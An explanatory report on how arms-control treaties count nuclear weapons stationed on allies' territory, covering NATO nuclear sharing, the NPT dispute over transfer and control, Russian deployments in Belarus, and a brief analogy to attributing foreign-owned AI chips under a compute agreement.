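# Counting rules for weapons stationed on allies' territory, and what they imply for foreign-owned AI chips

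## What a counting rule decides when a weapon stands on foreign soil

A counting rule is the provision of an arms control treaty that sets which items count, how many units each counts as, and whose limit they count against. Whose limit applies is usually obvious, because most weapons stand on the soil of the state that owns them. It is less obvious at Büchel Air Base in western Germany. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10 to 15 American B61-12 nuclear bombs are stored there. German Tornado jets would carry them in a war. If a treaty limited such bombs, its drafters would have to decide whether to count these against the American limit, the German limit, both or neither.

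No treaty has yet counted the American bombs kept in Europe for fighter jets. The American-Soviet and American-Russian nuclear treaties dealt with long-range ("strategic") weapons and with missiles launched from the ground, and these bombs are neither. Outsiders do not know how many there are. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, shows 150 on its map of NATO countries and adds that their locations are classified. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 100 in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. New deliveries were reported in the summer of 2025, but American authorities have not confirmed them, according to Euronews (2025).

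### Ownership, custody, control, territory and consent

When an American bomb is stored in the United States, it is on American soil, the United States owns it, American troops guard it, only the American president can order its use, and no other government has to consent. A treaty could base its counting rule on any one of these facts and the result would be the same, but for a bomb stationed abroad, the result depends on which fact the rule uses.

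Ownership is the simplest of the five. NATO itself owns no nuclear weapons, and the United States keeps ownership of the B61 bombs it assigns to allied aircraft (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*).

Custody means physical possession and guarding. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, where the arrangement resembles Büchel's, a US Air Force munitions squadron secures and maintains the bombs, and would pass custody to the Belgian air force if ordered to. Custody can therefore pass to an ally in a crisis without a change of ownership. Governments have also divided custody in peacetime. Under the arrangements of the late 1950s, at least one American "custodian" stayed with the weapons at all times, but the ally was responsible for their security.

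Control is the power to use a weapon or prevent its use, and it is the hardest of the five to establish from outside. In 1960 a joint committee of Congress found that control procedures for American weapons in Europe often existed more in theory than in practice. Some allies could have launched the weapons on their own, especially those already loaded on alert aircraft, even though the United States owned them and, on paper, had custody. President Kennedy temporarily halted further deployments to allies, and from 1962 the United States introduced permissive action links, coded locks on or inside the weapon that block unauthorised use. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security specialist whom Kristensen and colleagues cite, wrote that for another 15 years users could easily have bypassed the locks. The United States still holds the codes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,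 a Washington research organisation.

Germany also has some power over the bombs' use, despite the American lock. The jets and crews at Büchel are German, so the German government could refuse to fly the mission, although the United States could still remove the bombs and load them on its own aircraft. German legal guidelines from 2008 prohibited soldiers from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, but a 2018 revision reportedly dropped the prohibition. A German jet can deliver an American bomb only if both governments agree. A rule that assigned weapons to "the state in control" would therefore need to specify which of these powers counts as control.

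A rule based on territory gives a negotiator less information than its apparent simplicity suggests. Italy hosts American bombs at Aviano, where American F-16s would deliver them, and at Ghedi, where Italian Tornados would. Rules based on territory or on who owns the bomb treat the two bases alike, but a rule based on who owns the aircraft distinguishes them.

Consent is the host's agreement to stationing, which means another state keeping forces or weapons on its soil for longer than a transit or visit. Hosts of American bombs in Europe consent through bilateral stockpile agreements, which cover the bombs' introduction, storage, custody, security and release. A host can consent to one item and refuse another. Türkiye accepts an estimated 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik but does not let the United States base fighter-bombers there permanently, so in a crisis American aircraft would have to fly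 in to collect them. A host can also withdraw its consent. Two of the three parties that formed Germany's coalition government in 2021 had campaigned on removing the bombs from Büchel, but the coalition kept them. If it had decided to remove them, the United States would still have owned the bombs but would have needed somewhere else to put them.

### The parts of a counting rule

Any rule that counts weapons has to settle five things.

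The first thing a counting rule decides is which item to count. At Büchel, that could be the bomb, the aircraft that would carry it or the vault that holds it. The choice matters because the bomb is American and the aircraft is German.

A counting rule also sets the unit, or how much one item adds to the total, which can differ widely from a physical count. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), each American heavy bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, up to 150 bombers, and each Soviet or Russian one as 8, up to 180 bombers. Beyond those numbers, the treaty counted the missiles that the aircraft carried (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)*, 2022). Under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead. The same hundred American bombers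 equipped with these missiles would therefore count as 1,000 warheads under START I and 100 under New START.

A counting rule also needs an area of application, the territory within which items count. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered its parties' land in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. An American tank in Texas therefore did not count unless it was shipped to somewhere like Bavaria. Because the United States had no home territory in the area, the treaty counted only the American forces stationed abroad there. For stationed forces, the area can matter as much as whether the rule counts weapons against their owner or their host.

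An item's account is the state or group whose total it counts toward. Arms controllers call the assignment of an item to an account "attribution". In START, the word also covers the fixed number of warheads that the parties assigned to each type of missile or bomber.

The last part is the ceiling, the number that the account may not exceed, such as the 20,000 battle tanks the CFE Treaty allowed each alliance. A ceiling is meaningful only once the other four parts are set. "No more than 100 bombs" could refer to the bombs a state owns anywhere in the world, those it owns in Europe, or all those on its soil, whichever state owns them.

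Under a limit, the parties may hold an item up to a set number, so compliance depends on a total. Misattributing ten bombs shifts that total by ten, which may be tolerable if the total stays within the limit. Under a prohibition, by contrast, a single item can be a violation, so compliance depends on whether the item, or what a state has done with it, falls under the ban. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) sets no numerical ceiling. Its first two articles bar nuclear-armed parties from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them, and bar the other parties from receiving either. For Büchel, the NPT question is therefore who owns and controls the bombs, regardless of whether the vaults hold 10 or their full capacity of 44.

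### The possible answers

Drafters who face a weapon on an ally's soil have six basic choices, which the Büchel bombs can illustrate:

- The weapon counts for its owner, so the bombs add 10 to 15 to an American total and nothing to a German one.
- It counts for the host, and Germany must find room for the bombs under its own ceiling although it cannot arm them.
- It counts for both on separate accounts, once in a record of what the United States owns and once in a record of what is present in Germany.
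- It counts for the alliance, and NATO has one total that its members divide among themselves.
- It counts for nobody, either because the parties exempt it or because their treaty never covered that kind of weapon, as has been the case for these bombs.
- The treaty forbids the situation, by barring the owner from stationing the weapon or the host from accepting it.

These choices give different results when weapons move. Suppose the United States flew five bombs from Büchel to a base in England. The American owner's account and a NATO account would not change, but under host accounts Germany's would fall by five and Britain's would rise by five. If the bombs went back to the United States instead, Germany's host account would still fall by five. The effect on the American owner's account would depend on the treaty's area of application. It would stay the same under a worldwide treaty and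 fall by five under a treaty that covered only Europe. If therules for accounts and area don't fit together, a state can meet its limit by moving weapons a few hours' flight away.

A weapon can count toward both its owner's total and its host's without being double counted, provided each total has its own ceiling. An American total for bombs owned and a German total for bombs present measure different things, and an error arises only if someone adds them together.

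### The treaties and their present status

The table lists the main agreements that bear on these choices. Dates show when each agreement was signed, except for the 1967 and 1968 treaties, which are dated from when they opened for signature, and the 2017 ban, which is listed by its year of adoption.

| Treaty | Date | Parties | What it limits or bans | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties | from 1967 | States in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia | Nuclear weapons in the zone, including foreign ones stationed there | In force |
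| NPT | 1968 | Nearly all states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons; no numerical ceiling | In force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement and SALT II | 1972 and 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Long-range missile launchers; SALT II added heavy bombers | Interim Agreement expired in 1977; SALT II never entered into force |
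| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union, later its successor states | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 with the American withdrawal |
| CFE Treaty | 1990 | NATO and Warsaw Pact members, later 30 states | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | Russia withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended participation |
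| Adapted CFE Treaty | 1999 | 30 signatories | The same equipment, by owner and by territory | Never entered into force |
| START I | 1991 | United States, Soviet Union; then Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in its place | Long-range missiles, heavy bombers and their warheads | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | United States, Russia | The same classes, at lower levels | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
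| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | States without nuclear weapons; no NATO member | All nuclear weapons, including the hosting of another state's | In force since 2021 |

Russia suspended its implementation of the CFE Treaty in 2007. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, dates Russia's formal withdrawal to 10 May 2023 and the NATO members' suspension to 7 December 2023. The adapted treaty needed ratification by all 30 states, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed the process. Ukraine ratified it but never deposited its ratification document.

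New START expired after the United States did not reply to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty had limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association notes in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In *From declaration to feasibility*, the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three countries voluntarily promise to stay under New START's old limit of 700 deployed launchers, though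 it calls this far more ambitious than its other proposals.

No treaty with a numerical ceiling is now in force between the United States and Russia. The counting rules of the CFE and START treaties are useful as examples of what governments were once willing to sign, and some were in force for many years. The NPT, by contrast, still binds both the United States and Germany.

### The same question for AI chips

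An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor designed for the very large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. A data centre is one or more buildings that house computers, often with many thousands of such chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network connections. A compute agreement here means a proposed international agreement that would limit or monitor AI chips or their use. Suppose that an American company owns 100,000 chips in a data centre in the Persian Gulf, that a local firm runs and guards the building under a licence from the host government, and that a customer in a third country rents the chips over the internet. As with the bombs at Büchel, ownership, custody, control, territory and consent do not all lie with one state. Unlike the bombs, the chips belong to a company, so the parties would first have to agree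 which state the company belongs to. If a compute agreement set a ceiling for each state, its drafters would have to decide whether the 100,000 chips count for the United States, for the host, for both on separate accounts, for a group of allies or for nobody, or whether to forbid the installation.

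## How the NPT treats American nuclear weapons on NATO territory

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, including the United States and every country that hosts its bombs. The treaty does not cap the number of weapons, so the question at Büchel is whether the United States has given Germany something the treaty forbids it to give. Washington and its allies say it has not, because the bombs remain American wherever they are stationed. Many other parties disagree, including Russia since 2014.

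### What Articles I and II forbid

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties, including Germany, are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly", and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive such a transfer from anyone, make or acquire the weapons, or seek help in making them.

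The treaty defines neither "transfer" nor "control". Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, finds that the dictionary definitions of each word can support either side. "Transfer" can mean to convey something from one place to another, in which case the United States transferred each bomb when it flew it to Germany. It can also mean to hand over possession or control, in which case the United States has transferred nothing while its own troops guard the vault. "Control" can mean power over a thing, or only a restraining influence on it. A German government that can refuse to fly the mission has a restraining influence but no power to detonate the bomb.

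The words "directly, or indirectly" mean that the ban covers handing a bomb straight to an ally and handing it to an alliance or jointly owned force in which the ally has a share. They do not define what counts as a transfer.

### From the vault to the aircraft

Hood names five host states: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Outside estimates range from about 100 to 150 bombs, but the legal question does not depend on the total.

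Under this practice, which NATO calls nuclear sharing, the United States keeps ownership and custody of the weapons, and their codes, in peacetime. Allies provide aircraft and crews. The crews train for the mission and take part in an annual exercise, Steadfast Noon, which uses no live weapons. Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, which develops the alliance's nuclear policy.

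In a war, the American president would have to release the bombs to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who is always an American officer. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that crews could arm the weapons only after this release, and that the weapons would then come under NATO's control. The American squadron at Kleine Brogel would hand over its bombs, and a Belgian pilot would take off carrying an American nuclear weapon ready for use. Belgium is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so any legal defence of nuclear sharing has to account for that flight.

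### The Multilateral Force and the compromise wording

When negotiations on the treaty began, the United States wanted wording that would permit both this arrangement and a more ambitious one, the Multilateral Force. It had told its allies in December 1960 that it intended to create this force, in which crews of mixed nationality would operate nuclear-armed ships under NATO's supreme commander (earlier versions included submarines and bombers). American officials hoped that a share in the force would give West Germany the voice it wanted in nuclear matters and keep it from building its own bomb.

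Soviet leaders thought the multilateral force would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. In 1963 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the members might start with a rule of unanimity and then switch to majority votes, which would end the American veto. He did not object to NATO's existing arrangements. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his own allies that he would not oppose nuclear sharing as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name.

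The two governments' opening drafts reflected this disagreement. The American draft of August 1965 prohibited transfers into a non-nuclear state's "national control", whether directly or through an alliance, and anything else that would increase the number of states or organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". Both provisions would have allowed the Multilateral Force as long as Washington kept its veto. The Soviet draft of the following month denied non-nuclear states the right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff read this as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements as well as the Multilateral Force. But he guessed that Moscow might drop that wording if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force.

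Several other governments wanted a stricter treaty than either draft. The main forum for the negotiations was the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where India argued that members of military alliances should get no special treatment. Latin American states proposed an explicit ban on storing or deploying nuclear weapons on a party's territory, and Poland wanted to ban even a physical transfer that left ownership and control unchanged. By April 1966 the committee was deadlocked over the first two articles, and its members left the wording to the Americans and the Soviets.

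The United States and the Soviet Union reached a bargain in New York in September 1966, close to the one Keeny had predicted. The United States abandoned the Multilateral Force. According to Alberque, Soviet negotiators withdrew their language against participation in nuclear arrangements, access to the weapons, information for training, and "emplacement" on allied soil. In return they obtained a ban on transfers through a group of states. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted that the treaty should address only what it prohibited, and that it should cover warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carry them.

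Alberque concludes that the two governments deliberately wrote the text to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was a NATO official when he published the study, and his conclusion is the alliance's own position. The deletions are good evidence for it, because a government that withdraws a ban on emplacement can hardly claim later that it thought the ban was still there. His evidence of what Soviet officials said in the meetings is weaker, because it comes largely from American records. Gromyko also reserved the right to return to the subject of consultation among allies.

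American officials were unsure how much they had won. In October 1966 Rusk assured President Johnson that the draft would leave existing arrangements undisturbed and would even permit a multilateral body with non-nuclear members, provided the body did not own the warheads. Johnson approved the text but reportedly said there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept it. According to Hood, the wording was deliberately ambiguous because the Americans knew Moscow would not sign an explicit permission and wanted words both sides could accept.

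### The American answers of April 1967

West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had understood. In January 1967 its diplomats put 12 questions to William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency. The United States reduced these to four, wrote answers, and discussed them with its NATO allies in April. The answers remain the fullest statement of the American reading:

- The treaty deals with what it prohibits and not with what it permits. The prohibition covers bombs and warheads, so a state may transfer delivery systems as long as no bombs or warheads go with them.
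- The treaty does not deal with consultation and planning among allies, provided that no transfer of weapons or control results.
- Nor does it deal with the deployment of American-owned and American-controlled weapons on allied territory. Such deployment involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and from then on the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
- A future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, but no one could transfer weapons to a multilateral body that fell short of such a state.

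The exclusion of delivery systems also covered West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, which were German but would have carried American warheads.

In their answer on deployment, the Americans said that deployment involves no transfer until a decision to go to war, and so accepted that a transfer would follow such a decision. Their earlier draft would have avoided this problem. It banned only transfers into national control and the spread of an independent power to use the weapons, and a Belgian pilot who needs an American release has no independent power. The final text also bans transfer of the weapon itself, to anyone, so the Americans needed an exception for war, and the one they relied on is not in the text.

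On 28 April 1967, Foster gave the document to his Soviet counterpart in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, who took it without comment. When the Soviet delegation next spoke in the committee, on 18 May, it mentioned neither NATO nor the American answers, and according to Alberque it never raised either subject again during the negotiations. Washington wanted this result. American officials had written of achieving Soviet "silence, or non-contradiction", and Rusk had warned that the treaty would be in trouble if the two governments gave opposite accounts of it in public.

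The other negotiating states learned much less. Mohamed Shaker, whose 1980 history of the treaty Hood cites, wrote that the United States shared its interpretation with "key delegations". Hood and her research assistant found no sign in the committee's records that the full committee discussed it. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat confirmed that Sweden had signed without knowing of the American position, and said that allied use of the weapons in wartime went against Sweden's reasons for signing. Some information did reach Australia, which is outside NATO. *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1968) refers to a set of American interpretations that the embassy had sent to Canberra on 16 March, though it discusses them in connection with research and development.

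The United States deliberately waited until 9 July 1968, when the Senate was considering ratification, to publish the answers. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach had written in April that a public discussion before the treaty reached the Senate would serve neither American nor allied interests. The answers accompanied Rusk's letter submitting the treaty, so writers often call them the Rusk letter. By 9 July, 56 states had already signed the treaty, which had opened for signature on 1 July.

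### What Soviet silence proves

In international law, a state can become bound by a position it never endorsed if it stays silent when the circumstances call for an objection. Lawyers call this acquiescence, and the case that the Soviet Union acquiesced in the American reading is fairly strong. The Soviet government had that reading in writing for more than a year before the treaty opened for signature, and American officials had told it that public opposition would cause "a very serious problem". It had also told the Americans that it would wait for the congressional hearings before ratifying, so it knew what the administration had told the Senate by the time it completed its ratification in March 1970.

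But Katzenbach did not think silence amounted to agreement. In an April 1968 letter to the Secretary of Defense, he wrote that Articles I and II did not explicitly approve NATO's deployments because the Soviets had refused to endorse them. He expected the Soviets not to contradict the American interpretations, but said they might not agree and that "unilateral interpretations" could not bind them.

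Soviet silence makes it hard for Moscow to claim that the Americans deceived it or that the text obviously rules out the American reading. It does not show that the two governments agreed on every point. It also does not affect the rights of Sweden, India or any other party that had not seen the document, since a state cannot acquiesce in something it does not know about.

### The legal case, premise by premise

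NATO's defence of nuclear sharing rests on four premises:

1. The treaty permits whatever Articles I and II do not prohibit.
2. Stationing a bomb abroad under American ownership and custody transfers neither the bomb nor control over it.
3. Training allied crews and planning with allied governments do not transfer control either.
4. Handing the bomb to an allied crew in wartime would be a transfer, but by then the treaty would no longer apply.

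Those who defend stationing American bombs in NATO countries count a bomb as American for as long as the United States controls it. Critics who say that stationing itself breaches the NPT hold that a bomb's location has legal consequences, regardless of who holds the codes.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual method for judging such a dispute. Interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later agreements among the parties, and later practice if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning. If the meaning is still unclear, they may turn to the negotiating record. Hood applies a strict test to that record, counting a document only if all the negotiating states had access to it and it shows an understanding they shared. The 1967 answers fail this test, even though they are the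 best evidence of what Washington thought.

The least disputed premise is that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit. Even governments that disliked the result read the text this way. In September 1967 India complained that the draft did not address stationing or the training of allied forces, and in 1968 Mauritius said that the treaty did not prohibit storing nuclear weapons on the parties' territories.

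Critics of stationing point out that Article I mentions the transfer of weapons separately from the transfer of control. They argue that the drafters would not have needed both if transferring a weapon always meant transferring control. Hood does not find this decisive, because the drafters may also have wanted to ban a handover of control that left the weapon where it was. Critics also appeal to the treaty's purpose, arguing that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should not allow them to spread to five more countries. The allies reply that nuclear weapons spread only when another state gains ownership or control, so this argument also depends on what the disputed words mean.

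The negotiating record mostly supports the allies. In July 1966, before the final bargain, Mexico's delegate observed that neither the American nor the Soviet draft prohibited a nuclear power from stationing its own weapons abroad if it kept control of them. However, Czechoslovakia said the final wording left no loopholes for the spread of nuclear weapons "in any way". Hood takes this as a sign that some governments thought the treaty banned stationing. This is weak evidence, because a Soviet ally had other reasons to praise a text that Moscow had just agreed to.

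Training and planning raise the question of how much influence amounts to control. In January 1966 Johnson had proposed a clear test to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Under this test, a state acquires nuclear weapons when it can fire them without the "explicit concurrent decision" of an existing nuclear power. Germany therefore does not acquire nuclear weapons by taking part in the Nuclear Planning Group or by having its pilots practise with dummy bombs. But the treaty does not include Johnson's test. Many non-aligned states had objected strongly to any non-nuclear state taking part in nuclear decisions. Hood thinks they would have protested if they had realised that the final text allowed it, so she infers that they believed it did not.

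The American position also depends on how secure the weapons' coded locks were. In 1967 the United States told its allies that the deployed weapons were under American control, but by Bruce Blair's account the locks were still easy to bypass then. The United States had legal authority over the weapons throughout, but its practical ability to stop an ally from firing them was weaker than its answers suggested.

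### The wartime exception

The claim that the treaty lapses in war has the least support in the text. No article contains an exception for war. Article X allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but the party must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. Hood argues that a treaty with this procedure cannot also lapse automatically when fighting starts. She also cites draft articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2011. Under these articles, which are not binding, armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty.

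Hood also relies on the declaration that the parties adopted by consensus at their 1985 Review Conference. It linked strict observance of Articles I and II to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". She reads this as an agreement that both articles apply in wartime. The phrase is weak support for that reading, because the declaration does not mention war at that point and the NATO governments that joined the consensus gave no sign of abandoning their doctrine.

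The best evidence for the exception is the conversation between the two governments that drafted the treaty. Alberque reports that Rusk and Gromyko agreed in September 1966 that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". Foster later told the West Germans the same thing. If the records are accurate, the Soviet Union accepted some form of the exception before it received the written answers.

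Two difficulties remain. First, it is unclear how broad the exception is. Rusk and Gromyko were talking about general war, and the American negotiators in New York about nuclear war, but the 1967 answer refers only to "a decision" to go to war. That could cover a limited conventional conflict, and it does not specify who would have to make the decision. Second, most parties to the treaty were not present at these talks. Peru complained at the 1985 conference that some nuclear-weapon states had openly declared their intention to hand over weapons in a conflict.

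The other parties had no duty to answer the American position, even though most states ratified after July 1968, when anyone could read it in the Senate's papers. One government's explanation to its own legislature is not a proposal to the other parties. Hood notes that the International Court of Justice once used papers submitted to the Senate to interpret a treaty, in a case between Iran and the United States. However, that treaty had only two parties, and both relied on the papers. For states that never learned of the exception before signing, the text remains the safer guide, and it does not permit a handover in war.

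### Later practice

The parties' practice could have settled the ambiguity if they had consistently treated nuclear sharing as lawful. At the first Review Conference, in 1975, they declared by consensus that all of them had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, while the United States and the Soviet Union were both openly stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. This declaration is probably the strongest later practice in NATO's favour, although Yugoslavia put on record that the document did not reflect the conference's real disagreements.

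Objections became more explicit after that. In 1980 Morocco said it was difficult not to regard deployment on other states' territory as contrary to Article I. In 1985 Sri Lanka argued that both the host and the owner were in breach. The parties only "acknowledged" one another's declarations of compliance that year, and they came no closer to agreement in the 1990s. In 1990 Venezuela observed that Articles I and II did not explicitly prohibit stationing if the owner kept control. In 1995 the Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear-weapon state or a non-nuclear one. Germany replied that it had never received anything, because the United States had always kept command and control of the weapons in Germany.

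Hood concludes that the treaty prohibits a wartime handover and that its first two articles cannot settle whether stationing, training or joint planning is lawful. She had expected to find that they banned nuclear sharing altogether. A 2021 study by Mika Hayashi concluded that the treaty permits nuclear sharing, but Hood objects that it relied on secondary accounts of the negotiations and considered later practice only from 1995. The allies' best-supported claim is that peacetime stationing is lawful, since the Soviets withdrew their proposed ban on emplacement and several critics admitted that the final text did not contain one.

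Hood suggests that opponents should rely instead on Article VI, under which all parties must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. She argues that if the allies had made steady progress since joining the treaty, they would by now have at least begun to give up nuclear sharing. This argument avoids the dispute over "transfer" and "control", but its weakness is that Article VI does not specify which weapons must go first. Hood accepts in a footnote that the allies could take other steps towards disarmament before giving up nuclear sharing.

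### Russia, China and the non-aligned states

Russia first accused NATO of breaking the treaty at a preparatory meeting in 2014. It repeated the charge at the 2015 Review Conference, where its delegate called nuclear sharing "a blatant violation of articles I and II". Russia objected that NATO trained soldiers from non-nuclear states to use the weapons and included those states in nuclear planning. Alberque replies that Moscow was abandoning a policy it had followed since the mid-1960s. He has a point, because Soviet negotiators withdrew their proposed language on training and participation, among other subjects, in 1966. Russia made the accusation again in 2022. A year later, it announced that it would station its own nuclear weapons in Belarus and cited NATO's practice as precedent.

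Russia's change of position cannot alter what the Soviet Union accepted in 1968, but it makes it harder for NATO to claim that the parties now share a common understanding.

China has opposed nuclear sharing for longer, though its legal claim is more cautious. In 2005 it called on states to bring home all nuclear weapons deployed abroad. In 2022 its delegation said nuclear sharing "has never been universally and clearly recognized by all the parties" and was a form of proliferation. The delegation said sharing went against the treaty's purposes and principles, but did not expressly call it a breach of Articles I and II.

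The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, said in 2005 that nuclear-weapon states must refrain from nuclear sharing under any kind of security arrangement. By 2022 it was calling the practice "a clear violation" of the NPT by both the states that supply the weapons and the states that host them. NATO has argued since the 1960s, with little change, that the bombs in Europe remain under American custody and control and that no transfer has therefore taken place.

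### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met again in New York in spring 2026 and failed to agree on any statement about nuclear sharing. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had sought wording both sides could accept. The paragraph in his 13 May draft, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, noted "ongoing discussion" of "longstanding and evolving" sharing and extended deterrence arrangements, and said that dialogue about Articles I and II could strengthen the treaty. It took no position on whether sharing was lawful.

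Several NATO states objected even to this. They argued that nuclear sharing predated the treaty and was consistent with its wording, and some wanted the document to mention that American bombs had discouraged host countries from seeking their own. Other governments worried about new arrangements as well as the old ones. Sethi and Samudra (2026) point out that France's president had announced less than two months before the conference that he would extend nuclear cooperation to eight European partners.

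Sethi and Samudra write that by the third revision, the paragraph merely acknowledged "existing and evolving" arrangements, without taking a position on them. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, dates that revision to 21 May. The conference ended the next day, and Viet's fourth revision did not mention nuclear sharing. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Viet had also removed expressions of concern about possible new arrangements.

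According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Viet never put the final draft forward for adoption, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. The American delegation said it had been ready to accept the text. Even if all the other parties had accepted it too, they would not have taken a position on whether a state that hosts another's nuclear weapons is complying with Article II.

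## Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus and the appeal to the NATO precedent

In 2023 Russia said it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and it defended the plan by citing the American bombs in Europe. In the 1990s Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons left on its soil. It belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so Article II binds it as it binds Germany. Russia was now citing as precedent a NATO practice that it had called illegal as recently as 2022.

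### Announcements and agreements, 2022 to 2026

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Belarus voted on a new constitution. It dropped a ban on nuclear weapons on Belarusian territory, as Hood recounts. That June, Presidents Vladimir Putin of Russia and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus publicly discussed how Russia might train Belarusian pilots and modify their aircraft to carry nuclear bombs.

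Putin announced the deployment on 25 March 2023. He said that ten Belarusian aircraft were ready to carry nuclear weapons and that Russia had given Belarus launchers for the Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile (Fortune, 2023). Training would begin on 3 April and a storage site would be ready by 1 July, according to *Putin threatens to deploy nuclear weapons in Belarus* (2023), from the Warsaw research centre OSW. Putin said "the trigger" was a British plan to send Ukraine depleted-uranium shells, which are armour-piercing rounds, not nuclear weapons. In the remarks translated in Reuters' *What did Putin say on tactical nuclear weapons and Belarus?* (2023), he added that Lukashenko had long been asking for the deployment anyway.

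Putin announced on 16 June 2023 that a first batch of warheads had arrived, and Lukashenko said in late December that the shipments were complete. A year later he spoke of "dozens" of warheads.

Russia and Belarus signed a security treaty on 6 December 2024. Article 6 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on either country with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of either. A decision to use the weapons hosted by Belarus for its protection "is made in the procedure approved by the sides", as quoted in Interfax's *State Duma ratifies Russia-Belarus Security Guarantees Treaty*. The treaty runs for ten years and renews automatically. Putin signed the ratification law in February 2025, and the two presidents later exchanged instruments of ratification.

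In mid-December 2025 Lukashenko announced the arrival of the Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates that it can carry several warheads about 3,500 km, a range that the INF Treaty banned until 2019.

During a large Russian nuclear exercise in May 2026, Belarusian forces practised receiving nuclear warheads and fitting them to Iskander missiles. The chief of Russia's General Staff said that nuclear munitions had gone to both Russian and Belarusian units.

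### Evidence from imagery and analysts

There is good independent evidence for the delivery systems and the building work. Belarus's 465th Missile Brigade operates Iskanders and fired them at a Russian range during the May exercise, according to OSW's *Nuclear force exercises in Russia and Belarus* (2026). The likely storage site is a Cold War depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus. A leaked CIA document reported that a senior Russian defence official inspected a facility in the area in February 2023. A satellite image showed that part of the depot had four layers of fencing by January 2024. The Federation of American Scientists judges in *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* that the first two layers would not have been enough for storing warheads.

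The evidence for warheads is much weaker. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, found no conclusive public evidence that Russia had stored any in Belarus by March 2026. Russia would most likely move warheads to the depot by rail, but workers were still finishing its rail line and loading platform then, more than two years after Lukashenko had called the shipments complete. This doesn't rule out an earlier delivery by other means.

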